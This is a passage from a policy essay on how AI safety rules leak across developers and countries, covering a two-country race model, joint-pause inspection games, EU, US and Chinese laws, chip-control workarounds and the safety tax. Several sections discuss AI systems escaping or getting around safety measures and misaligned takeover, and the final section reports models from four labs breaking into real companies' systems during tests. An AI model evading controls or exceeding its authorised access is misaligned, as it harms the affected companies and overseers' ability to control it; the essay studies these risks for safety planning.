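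But the risk from a unit of AI development depends on who does the work, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory emits it. In the earlier example, the most and least careful developers had hazards of 0.050 and 0.368, which we can treat here as hazards per unit of work. If a rule stops 10 units of work at the careful developer and 4 of them move to the careless one, 40 percent of the work has leaked. The careful developer's hazard falls by 0.50, but the careless developer's rises by 1.47, so the leakage of risk is almost 300 percent. Timing also matters more in AI, because the danger may depend a great deal on who reaches a given capability first and how long the others then keep going, while the climate doesn't depend on which country finishes a factory first.

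Nobody has measured a leakage rate for an AI safety rule. The best available substitute is a model with two countries in it.

### A follower that learns from the leader

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan adds a second country to his model of the takeoff period. One country leads, and its labs can be put under domestic rules. The other follows at full speed whatever the leader does, and its capability grows in two ways:

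follower's progress per month = its own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term is diffusion, the spread of methods and discoveries from the leader. Gan's value for δ is 0.106, so diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. The follower starts six months behind, and 81 percent of its progress at that point comes from diffusion. If it had the leader's capability on the same date, its own research would be 13 percent as fast as the leader's. Its safety knowledge grows half as fast as the leader's does at full speed.

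If the leader halts, the follower has less and less to learn from it as the gap closes, and has to cover the last stretch mostly by its own research. It therefore takes 12 months to make up a six-month lag. In a simplified version where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the formula is

catch-up time = ln(1 + u)/δ

where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts. The catch-up time is twice the lag if u is about 3.9, which means that diffusion supplies 80 percent of the follower's progress.

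Gan calculated that percentage rather than measuring it, by taking the lag and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and working out how much diffusion would make them consistent. With the same 12-month catch-up time, a four-month lag would imply that 94 percent of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, and an eight-month lag would imply 58 percent.

A leader that slows down without halting can also lose its lead if its research is slower than the follower's own and it doesn't finish first. The common rule for identical labs limits capability research to 0.06 percent of compute, but with a foreign follower in the model, this lets the follower overtake after about 13.6 months. To stay ahead until they finish, the leading country's labs need to spend at least 0.85 percent of compute on capability research, and at that pace the global probability of catastrophe is 72 percent.

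### Two safety rules that backfire

Gan then tests two rules that sound sensible for a country worried about its own labs. The first is a monthly risk ceiling, which slows development just enough to keep the leader's hazard below a limit and moves the freed compute into safety research. The second is a lag, which requires labs to do their research with a model from a fixed number of months earlier, so that they have had time to study it.

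If Gan ignores the follower, the ceiling lowers the leader's own probability of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, and the lag lowers it to 68 percent. When the follower races, both rules raise the global probability of catastrophe, from 80 percent with no rule to 97 percent under the ceiling and 87 percent under the lag.

The table splits each global probability according to where the catastrophe starts. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

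| Rule for the leading country | Starts with the leader | Starts with the follower | Global probability | Global probability if the follower's danger continues after the leader finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full-speed race) | 67% | 13% | 80% | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 49% | 47% | 97% | 99% |
| Lag on the model used for research | 51% | 36% | 87% | 97% |
| 25% of compute for safety, taken from customers | 41% | 16% | 57% | 99% |
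| 5% for capability research, 25% for safety | 11% | 31% | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause, compute moved to safety | 19% | 10% | 29% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, compute moved to customers | 53% | 18% | 71% | 96% |

Both rules slow the leader late in the takeoff period. The ceiling takes effect then because the monthly hazard is highest. Models are also improving fastest then, so having to use an old one causes the longest delay. In a full-speed race, the leader gets through this stretch quickly and finishes with the follower still well behind. Under the ceiling, the leader spends much longer near the top of the scale. The follower comes within a month and a half of catching up and runs very dangerous systems with much less safety knowledge.

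Converting the percentages into cumulative hazard gives a leakage rate. The ceiling removes about 0.34 from the leader's hazard and adds about 2.2 to the follower's, so its leakage is between 600 and 700 percent. The lag's leakage is a little under 300 percent. The follower does more harm because it has more time, not because work moves abroad. It runs at full speed in every case, and it even learns slightly less from a slower leader.

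That explanation depends on the assumption, in Gan's main case, that the whole world is safe from this kind of catastrophe once either country finishes the takeoff period, for example because the winner uses its AI systems to defend everyone. Any delay to the leader then also delays the end of the follower's danger. The last column of the table shows the results without this assumption, when the follower carries on until it finishes too. The reversal disappears in this case. The ceiling makes no visible difference, and the lag lowers the global probability slightly, from 99 to 97 percent.

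Which assumption is right matters more than any of the numbers. A government that expects its leading lab to make the world safe has reason to fear late delays. If it instead expects careless followers to stay dangerous afterwards, it has much less to gain from its lab finishing first and a great deal from making the followers safer. Under the second assumption, with 7.7 percent of compute going to capability research and 25 percent to safety, the global probability is 90 percent. It falls to 51 percent if the follower's safety research is as productive as the leader's, and to 35 percent if the follower keeps its weaker programme but adopts half of what the leader learns about safety.

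### Rules that leak less

A rule that makes the leader safer without slowing it down has no leakage in this model. If labs raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of compute by diverting chips from serving customers, they still finish on time, and the global probability of catastrophe falls from 80 to 57 percent. The follower is as dangerous as before, and its contribution rises from 13 to 16 points only because fewer futures end early in a catastrophe at the leader.

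Fixed shares of compute can work even though they slow the leader. They apply from the first month, so they spread the delay over the whole period, including the early part when models are weak. With 5 percent for capability research and 25 percent for safety, the global probability is 41 percent. The AI Futures Project has proposed a rule that labs use at least 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety, which would produce this split if they used the rest for capability research.

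Among rules that bind only one country, a 12-month pause at the start, with capability research switched to safety research, gives the lowest global probability, at 29 percent. But the pause lasts as long as the follower needs to catch up, so the follower draws level just as it ends, and a leader that restarted a month late would have lost its lead. If labs instead use the freed compute to serve customers and do no safety research during the pause, the global probability is 71 percent.

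### Why a joint pause runs out of time

If both countries stop capability research and continue safety research, neither gains on the other. A joint pause of 12 months lowers the global probability to 27 percent, hardly better than the leader pausing alone, but a joint pause can last longer. It lowers the probability to 7 percent after 24 months and to 2.3 percent after 36, again assuming that the first country to finish ends the danger for both. If the follower's danger continues, 79 percent remains even after a 24-month pause.

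A joint pause has a time limit because both countries keep adding chips while they wait, so a country that breaks the agreement in its second year can move much faster than one that breaks it in its first week. If the trailing country starts cheating at the beginning of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the paused leader. If it starts after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. Inspectors who take ten months to discover a secret programme would catch it in time at the beginning but not a year later, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

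Gan uses a simple game to work out when the agreement would fail. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time. Inspectors find a secret programme m times a month on average, so the chance that they find it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A country that is caught in time gets only the 1.0 from an open race. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

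e^(−mw) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 is no more than 2.5

This requires mw to be at least 0.38, or a 32 percent chance of being caught in time. As w shrinks, m has to rise, and inspections cost each country 27 × m. Neither country will pay more than 1.5, its gain from a joint pause compared with a race. The cost of the required inspections reaches 1.5 when w is 6.9 months, and the follower's catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause.

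Halving the cost of inspections would extend the limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. If the agreement also commits the follower to match the leader's safety research, pausing becomes more attractive and the limit becomes 25.5 months. Countries have less time when they are more similar. A follower with as many chips as the leader, but still six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could start at the original cost of inspections. The AI Futures Project has proposed a joint pause of five years, from 2035 to 2040, far longer than any of these limits. In Gan's model, also freezing the number of chips would remove the time limit, because catch-up time falls only when research capacity grows.

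The dates depend on payoffs and a cost of inspections that Gan chose, so they are not forecasts. His payoffs are also milder than his own risk figures imply. If the race were as dangerous as the one he simulates, the leader would at first rather stay paused than restart in response to cheating, so its threat to restart would not be credible. Safety research makes a race less deadly over time, and in this more dangerous case an agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The game also treats overtaking a paused leader as a victory. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months and still finishes first.

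### Who is bound by what

Existing laws differ in what brings a developer under them. This largely determines how easily a developer can escape.

| Rule | What brings a developer under it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Offering a general-purpose model in the European Union | In force, with fines possible since August |
| California's SB 53 | Training with a very large amount of compute, with more duties for companies with high revenue | In force since January |
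| New York's RAISE Act | Being a large developer whose models operate in the state | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| China's generative AI measures | Offering a service to the public in mainland China | In force since 2023 |
| US chip rule | Using controlled chips to serve companies with headquarters in China | In force since 19 November |

The EU law covers foreign companies that supply AI systems to the European market, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. Since 2 August, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes, impose fines and have a model withdrawn. Fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue. For Anthropic, that would be about $2 billion at its rate of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The office sent its first formal requests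 for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, with extra questions for developers of models that pose "systemic risk", the law's term for the dangers of the most advanced models.

Developers can show that they comply with the law by signing a voluntary code of practice. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). No Chinese company was on the first list (TechInformed), and none has joined since. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and show their compliance in some other way. The signatures are therefore better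 evidence of how willing companies are to cooperate than of which companies the law binds.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This last duty is unusual because laws that apply to products on sale are less able to regulate a model that a company uses only for its own research. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents, and large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

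Thresholds like these can create leakage inside a country. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* warns that companies may restructure to stay below a cutoff based on compute or model size. Under the revenue threshold, a small company with a powerful model has fewer duties than a large one with the same model.

China requires companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public a service that could influence opinion. Organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China are exempt. The rules can therefore delay a chatbot in Shanghai without slowing the research behind it. OpenAI has warned that safety rules will drive development to places with little oversight, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the idea of a Chinese "wild west" largely a myth. The paper's claim is fair for consumer products, though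 China's rules do less to address loss of control during research.

The United States has no national law on frontier safety. Five American developers have signed the voluntary White House accord, and several bills in Congress have not passed. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

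Gan's warning matters most for the SAFE AI Act, the only one of these measures that would directly set the pace of American development. Limits that apply from an early stage would be less likely to backfire than limits that tighten as models become more dangerous. The laws already in force mostly require companies to write plans, run tests and report accidents. They slow developers very little, so they probably cause little leakage, but they also remove less risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn parts of it into law.

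### Chip controls and the ways around them

American export controls on chips bind developers that trail the leaders, not the leaders themselves. They are also the clearest evidence of leakage in AI policy, because the US government has had to rewrite them repeatedly to close gaps.

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Those restrictions did not stop Chinese companies from buying chips for subsidiaries elsewhere, so in November 2023 the government began requiring licences for those sales too. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the controls, confirmed in May that this requirement still applied, wherever the subsidiary is.

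Chinese companies could still rent chips in other countries' data centres without importing any. BIS (2026) announced a rule on 15 November to stop companies from getting around the restrictions this way. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the details. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, a 2022 model, and data centres that share work over a network count together. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Officials feared that chips were being passed on from Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, so the rule also requires licences for chips going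 to those countries, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

The controls slow Chinese developers without cutting them off. A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) lets companies apply for licences to sell some chips to China, as long as shipments of each product are no more than half of what American customers receive.

How much time this gains depends on where the followers' progress comes from. In Gan's model, chip controls slow the follower's own research, while better security at the leading labs reduces diffusion. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months. If the leader uses the extra time for a longer pause, the global probability falls from 29 to 24 percent. Halving diffusion instead lengthens the catch-up time to 14.9 months and lowers the probability to 18 percent. The two changes are not equally hard, and Gan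 doesn't estimate the cost of either.

Stricter controls could gain more time. If they immediately halved the speed of the follower's own research, Gan's simplified formula would give a catch-up time of about 16 months.

### Customers who switch

Developers can't easily relocate, since they need large data centres, electricity, scarce chips and specialised staff. There is no well-known case of a frontier developer leaving a country to escape a safety law. Customers can switch developers much more easily, because a business can replace one model with another in days.

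Some American businesses already use Chinese models. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relied heavily on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, and called Qwen good, fast and cheap.

Airbnb's choice of Qwen wasn't a response to a safety rule, so it doesn't measure leakage. It does suggest that some customers would switch if a rule made American models much more expensive or delayed their release. If the best open-weight models stayed about three months behind, a delay of a few months would be enough for them to catch up.

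The danger from such switching depends on how much revenue moves with the customers and how they use the new model. Someone who downloads a free model gives its developer little or no money, so the switch may do little to speed up Chinese research. It does take revenue from American developers, which could slow their research. The switch can increase the risk of misuse immediately, because the new model may lack the old one's safeguards. It adds most to the risk of losing control if businesses let the less reliable model act on its own. The American government can still regulate that use, because a company that runs a Chinese model in Ohio is subject to American law even if the model's developer is not.

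### What a country gains by regulating alone

The usual objection to domestic safety rules is that foreign competitors will ignore them. This objection is strongest against rules that slow down a leading country's developers, and much weaker against rules that make those developers safer at the same speed. It also does not account for several ways a national rule can affect foreigners.

A large market gives a government influence over companies based elsewhere. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) notes that some scholars see the EU AI Act's wide reach as a way to stop developers from escaping it by moving. A developer can avoid the law only by giving up European customers, and American companies have so far chosen to stay. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that, just before enforcement began, OpenAI described how its safety work matches the code.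 xAI signed the code's safety chapter even though it rejected the rest and got an F on the Future of Life Institute's index.

A developer can sign a code without changing what happens in its laboratory. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which campaigners and researchers, including Stuart Russell, complained that the law's strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. One of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the law objected that the EU had learned of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face from the company's blog. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had, whether these affected Europe, and what they changed afterwards. Without the law, it would have had to rely on the companies' goodwill for answers. Market access is a weaker tool against developers of open-weight models, because an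 order to withdraw a model cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded.

Governments also copy one another's laws. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, three months after California enacted its law, she said that it built on California's framework. This is encouraging, but copying is easier between states with similar politics, so the example is only weak evidence that China would copy a burdensome rule from the United States.

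The economic cost of acting alone also varies by country. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on regulation in the United Kingdom, argues that most economic gains will come from using AI rather than developing it. If so, a country could regulate frontier developers without losing much growth, as long as its businesses can still buy good models. This argument applies better to Britain, which has few frontier developers, than to the United States, where several of the world's most valuable companies depend on AI.

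Domestic rules may also help a government negotiate. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the EU renewed its push for a global agreement in November, hoping that the American midterm elections had made one more likely. The EU supports a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. The United States has resisted international rules. A government that already inspects its own developers can at least show a partner that inspections are possible, and can offer the partner access to the same records. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that the United States and its allies could apply harsher pressure by withholding advanced chips from countries that refuse to supervise how developers use them.

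Restraint can also weaken a country's negotiating position. If a country has already slowed its developers unconditionally, its rival benefits without giving anything in return. In Gan's game, each country accepts inspections because refusing leads to a race, so it loses that reason if the other country has promised never to race. A government can avoid this by imposing safety requirements immediately but making any limit on speed conditional on a similar limit abroad. The leading companies did something similar when they stopped promising to pause alone. The weakness of both approaches is that no one slows down if everyone waits for someone else to go first.

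## Choosing safety methods that not every developer will adopt

Developers beyond the reach of any rule choose their own safety methods, and one in a hurry will probably reject a method that slows it down. Anyone deciding which methods to work on therefore has to consider who would use each one, as well as how well it works.

### Two methods and three developers

A method's value to the whole industry is a sum over developers:

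expected fall in total hazard = Σ a_i × r_i × h_i

Here h_i is developer i's hazard, r_i is the fraction of it that the method would remove, and a_i is the chance that the developer adopts the method.

Suppose three developers have cumulative hazards of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.40 over some period. Method X removes 60 percent of a developer's hazard, but it costs so much that only the most careful developer uses it. Method Y removes only 20 percent, but it is cheap enough that all three use it.

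| Developer | Hazard | Removed by X | Removed by Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most careful | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Middle | 0.15 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Least careful | 0.40 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

An analyst who modeled a single average developer, with a hazard of 0.20, would calculate that X removes 0.12 and Y 0.04, making X three times as effective. Across the three developers, however, Y removes four times as much hazard as X. The probability of catastrophe is 45.1 percent with neither method, 43.4 percent with X and 38.1 percent with Y. The analyst's mistake would be to assume that the developer would adopt whichever method worked best.

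X is the better method if the one developer that uses it accounts for more than a third of the total hazard, because Y is a third as effective. In the example, that developer is the most careful one, and it accounts for only a twelfth of the total. If it were so far ahead in capability that its hazard was 0.40 and the least careful developer's was 0.05, X would remove 0.24 and Y would remove 0.12. This possibility is worth taking seriously because the most capable developers in late 2026 are mostly also the most careful.

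X would also do as well as Y if the middle developer adopted it, or if the least careful one had a little over a one-in-three chance of adopting it. A careful developer can use both methods, so the choice between them matters mainly to researchers and funders, who have to decide which to develop first.

The sum leaves out the possibility that an expensive method slows down the developer that uses it. If the delay gave the least careful developer more time in the lead and raised its hazard by just 7.5 percent, from 0.40 to 0.43, X would have no net benefit.

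### The safety tax

Whether a developer adopts a safety method depends largely on its safety tax, which is the speed, money or performance the developer gives up by using it. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about the extra development time needed to align an advanced system. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano discussed the wider idea of an "alignment tax" in a talk published in April 2020. *Alignment tax*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI.

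Christiano distinguished between paying the tax and reducing it. Developers can be persuaded to accept the tax one at a time, or helped to agree to accept it together. Reducing the tax means making existing kinds of AI easier to align, or speeding up work on the kinds that are already easier to align. Both approaches raise the chance of adoption, a_i, but only the first requires developers to give something up.

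Christiano's *Desiderata for AI alignment* set a demanding target for reducing the tax. He wrote that avoiding building an unsafe AI system is easy, since a developer could build a spreadsheet instead, so what matters is how much the developer has to sacrifice. Ideally, an aligned system would be as efficient and capable as the best system anyone could build by any means. He would count a method as a success if the share of resources it needed fell towards zero as AI became more powerful.

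Christiano's main reason was competition. No developer can safely be the only one to use a method that makes its systems less efficient, because the most efficient systems will then come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe. Society will accept some loss of efficiency for safety, but the larger the loss, the harder it is to get everyone to accept it. Christiano also thought that researchers could easily fool themselves about the size of this loss. They can often tell that a method reduces efficiency but can rarely tell how much it will do so years later, so they are tempted to assume that the loss will be tolerable.

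That standard is a useful goal but too strict a test of which methods are worth having. In the example, X places a substantial burden on developers, but it would still match Y if one more developer could bear that burden.

The tax also has several dimensions. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* separates a method's cost, the performance of the resulting system, and when the method is ready. In one of its examples, a system designed to avoid having a big impact on the world might cost little extra and be ready fairly soon, but it would be much less useful than its competitors.

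Developers differ in which of these they would accept most readily. Alphabet could pay for extra compute more easily than a company that depends on AI sales. xAI would probably object most to delay, while Anthropic and OpenAI would probably object most to slightly worse performance. A researcher who knows which developer is the most dangerous can try to reduce the part of the tax that developer minds most.

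### What cheaper compute does to safety

A third party can also change what safety costs by changing the price of compute. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers that buy compute and divide it between performance, p, and safety, s:

p = B × (compute for performance)^β

s = A × (compute for safety)^α × p^(−θ)

A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance. The variable s is the developer's odds of not causing a disaster, so an s of 4 means an 80 percent chance of safety. The safety tax, θ, is how much harder a system becomes to keep safe as its performance improves. When θ is negative, better performance makes safety easier, as it might if customers bought only self-driving cars that were both capable and safe.

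Whether cheaper compute improves safety depends on θ. If α and β are both 0.5 and cheaper compute leads every developer to double its use for each purpose, s is multiplied by 2^(0.5 − 0.5θ). An 80 percent chance of safety then falls to 74 percent if θ is 2, and rises to 83 percent if θ is 0.5. Jensen and colleagues found that when developers are identical, a higher compute price makes them safer only if θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 here.

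When only one developer gets a discount, a large enough discount can make the chance of a disaster arbitrarily small. The other developers can no longer compete, so the favoured one can stop worrying about performance and spend its cheap compute on safety. It is then in much the same position as the developer in a single-developer model, which would win however little it spent on performance. Jensen and colleagues note that this result depends on the winner's reward being fixed. If more performance were valuable in itself, even a developer with no serious rival would keep buying it.

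A moderate discount can make things worse. In one set of examples, one developer gets twice as much performance as its rival from the same compute, and the discount halves the price. With a moderate safety tax, the discount is best given to the more productive developer, because a bigger lead lets it spend more on safety. With a very high tax, giving no discount is best. With a low tax, the less productive developer is the better choice if either developer can cause a disaster, because without the discount it falls further behind and cuts corners on safety.

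Helping the more careful developer can also backfire. Jensen and colleagues first define a careful developer as one that believes safety is hard to achieve. The discount should go to that developer if only the winner of the race can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is trivially easy. If the two developers' beliefs are closer, or if both can cause a disaster, helping the careful one may reduce safety.

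They also tried defining a careful developer as one that would lose more in a disaster. In many cases, the discount then did more good when the less careful developer had it. A careless developer cuts safety sharply when it falls behind, but can spend more on safety when it is comfortably ahead. The careful developer gives up less safety under pressure, so it needs the discount less.

These results come from a computer search for strategies that no developer would want to change, repeated for many parameter values. The researchers call their claims robust observations about the model because they did not prove them. Developers in the model also make all their choices at once, so none can respond to the others as the race goes on. But companies already charge different prices for compute, for example through partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers. A cloud provider or government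 that wants to support a careful developer should not assume that a little support will make the outcome slightly better.

### Planning by willingness and time

Some writers on alignment have started to plan for several kinds of developer. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, described four situations in *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025).

In the most cautious scenario, a developer follows standards that would make the overall risk minimal if everyone followed them. Shlegeris usually takes this to mean less than a 1 percent chance that its AI systems escape in their first year of use, and less than 5 percent if the systems are trying hard to get around its safety measures. He doubts that developers will hold themselves to this under competitive pressure. A "rushed reasonable developer", which wants to be careful but has little time, is more likely. A "rushed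 unreasonable developer" has little time and makes little effort. A developer in a war for survival might be as willing to lose to its own AI systems as to the enemy, and would accept much greater risks.

Shlegeris thought planning focused too much on a responsible developer with a substantial lead. The 2025 plan for Magma is written for such a company. He instead considered an unreasonable developer where only ten employees are seriously worried about misalignment. They have little influence, so they can only use methods that need little compute and don't make anyone else's work harder. Their colleagues will undo anything more disruptive.

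Ryan Greenblatt, who helped develop these ideas, published *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* in October 2025, which also sorts situations by how willing people are to act and how much time they have. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a rough 2026 plan by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen for Plan C. In Plan C, a responsible company has a lead of one to twelve months and would slow down for several months to reduce the risk of a takeover.

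Even this is a fairly hopeful case. Greenblatt and Larsen wrote that a takeover by misaligned AI was arguably the most likely outcome of their plan, and that they expected companies to do something much less reasonable. In Plan D, the leading company may keep training stronger systems with its safety team unable to stop it. Plan A needs far more willingness than either. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A and describes the American and Chinese governments delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

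In the roadmap, Plan C's success depends partly on the safety tax. If the leader finds a way to align AI with a low tax, it can give the method to its competitors, and they will use it. If the tax stays high, competitors that are racing hard will refuse the method and will probably lose control of their systems. The leader must then stay ahead of them while bearing a tax that they avoid, or stop them through regulation or sabotage. Even a method that fully solves the technical problem could therefore leave the leader with an equally hard political problem if its tax is high.

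### Where safety researchers should work

The example with X and Y also applies to where people work. A new team at the most careful developer could remove at most that developer's entire hazard of 0.05. A team at the least careful developer would remove the same amount by cutting that developer's hazard by an eighth.

Shlegeris therefore wants every major developer to have at least some staff who will work hard on misalignment with a minimal budget. He usually advises people against leaving a company that has very few such staff, though his advice depends on their skills. He thinks one more person makes much less difference to the safety measures at Anthropic, where many people already work on them. Anthropic may still be a good place to do research that other companies can use.

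The right kind of research depends on who is ahead. If one irresponsible company leads, Shlegeris suggests that responsible companies behind it should perhaps prioritize developing methods the leader can adopt over reducing the risks of their own systems. If several companies are equally advanced and some are irresponsible, worried staff at the irresponsible ones should concentrate on preventing a disaster there, and can leave research for everyone's benefit to people at the more responsible companies.

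Readers of the post raised serious doubts about how much ten people could do. Shlegeris sometimes imagines them having 3 percent of the company's compute. One commenter thought 0.3 percent was more realistic, though still enough for some useful work. Another said 3 percent was probably more than the share OpenAI once promised a safety team and then withdrew.

One commenter raised a more basic objection, that almost every useful safety measure changes someone else's work. Even collecting the necessary information means bothering other people. The commenter accepted one partial exception, reviewing records of the company's internal AI use after the fact, especially if the review also produced information the company wanted. Others warned that an irresponsible company might keep its teams apart, stop hiring people who worry about misalignment, or prevent them from publishing evidence of danger.

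These objections make it doubtful that ten ordinary researchers could remove an eighth of the risk from a careless developer. Shlegeris agreed that some of the ten would need unusual drive and political skill. Outsiders can improve the researchers' chances by preparing methods that a small team could run by itself.

### What to publish

A safety discovery is a best-shot good, but it protects only the developers that use it. Publishing it can make other developers more likely to use it. In the example, publishing X would remove another 0.09 of hazard if doing so persuaded the middle developer to adopt X.

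Publishing can also do harm if the findings help others build stronger systems. Suppose the least careful developer ignored the safety advice and used the other findings to move faster. If that raised its hazard by 22.5 percent, from 0.40 to 0.49, the gain would disappear. A paper on how to test a model for deception is much less likely to have this effect than a full account of how a company trained the model.

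*AI 2040* goes much further than publishing safety research. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the proposal would force AI labs to be more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), developers would have to publish what happens in the data centres where they train frontier models, including the models' designs, training methods and alignment techniques. Data centres that serve customers could stay private. The disclosures are meant to speed up safety science, expose dangerous practices and make an agreement easier to enforce.

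The proposal also forbids the rapid progress that could come from automating AI research, which limits how far a careless developer could exploit what others publish. With no such agreement in place today, a company that published its training methods would give competitors the same help without that limit. Plan A's advice on openness therefore doesn't apply to Plans C and D, where a company would do better to publish its safety methods and keep the rest private.

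### Minimum standards and best practice

Much safety work aims to improve best practice among careful developers. A minimum standard instead raises what is required of every developer. In the example, a rule that made the least careful developer adopt Y would reduce the hazard by 0.08, which is more than the most careful developer's entire hazard.

A low minimum may tempt careful developers to do no more than it requires. If the most careful developer dropped X and used only Y, its hazard would rise by 0.02, which is much less than the rule would reduce the hazard from the least careful developer. This increase would be more serious if the most careful developer were far ahead and accounted for most of the danger.

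A higher standard does more good if every developer obeys it. Requiring X from all three would remove 0.36 and lower the probability of catastrophe to 21.3 percent. If the rule could not be enforced on the least careful developer, it would remove only 0.12, the same as the cheap method that everyone adopts voluntarily. Christiano expected such rules to be difficult to enforce within one country and harder between countries. A government that is unsure whether it can enforce a rule on every developer should therefore put more weight on cheap methods that foreign developers might adopt anyway.

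### When a costly method spreads

The case for cheap methods is weaker if the cost of thorough ones falls. A thorough method might start as an expensive experiment at one developer and become a routine part of training once engineers simplify it. Some methods may also improve a product. One commenter on Shlegeris's post suggested measures that catch jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules. A company might want such measures for commercial reasons alone.

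If one developer uses X, legislators may also find it easier to require X everywhere. A legislator who proposes an untested method has to answer the objections that it won't work and that no company could afford it. If a company already uses the method and still sells competitive models, the legislator can answer both by pointing to that company. The 0.03 that X removes at the most careful developer may therefore matter less than its other benefits.

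If X will either stay with the most careful developer or spread to all three from the start of the dangerous period, it needs only about a one-in-four chance of spreading to be a better choice than Y. X can also be worthwhile if it spreads late. If three quarters of the hazard came from the second half of the capability scale, as in Gan's calibration, and X reached the other two developers halfway up that scale, it would remove about 0.28, more than twice as much as Y.

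A legislature may not have time to act by the halfway point. A lab at full speed would finish about three months later, so a law would have to be ready beforehand. If developers adopt a method slowly, by copying one another, it might also spread too late to address most of the danger. Thorough methods are therefore a better choice for researchers who expect years of warning, or who think governments are already inclined to act.

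Methods that are easy to adopt may also be less effective than they look. Christiano warned that many approaches to alignment stop working as AI systems become more powerful. If Y removed only 5 percent of each developer's hazard, it would do no more good than X does at one developer. There is some early evidence that safety can keep up with capability. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which helpful and harmless language models improved in similar ways with size. But a model that refuses harmful requests is much easier to produce than one that people can control when it is more capable than they are.

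A method that is easy to adopt and seems to work might also encourage developers to go faster, as better safety research does in Gan's race. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* acknowledges that good plans could become an excuse for "full speed ahead", which would be disastrous if the plans failed. Y is therefore most valuable when developers adopt it without taking risks they would otherwise have avoided.

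## When a single-developer model is good enough

An analyst can use a single-developer model to study whether a safety method works, but not how many companies will use it. The model is good enough if at least one of these conditions holds: the question is technical and has the same answer for every developer; one developer is so far ahead that the others can't affect the outcome; an enforced rule makes all developers act alike; or the differences between developers don't change which strategy is best. In late 2026, many technical questions meet the first condition, but no developer is that far ahead, and no common rule limits how fast developers build AI.

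### The same failure at four companies

The best evidence that different developers can share a technical problem is the accidents of 2026, when models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model typically has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text.

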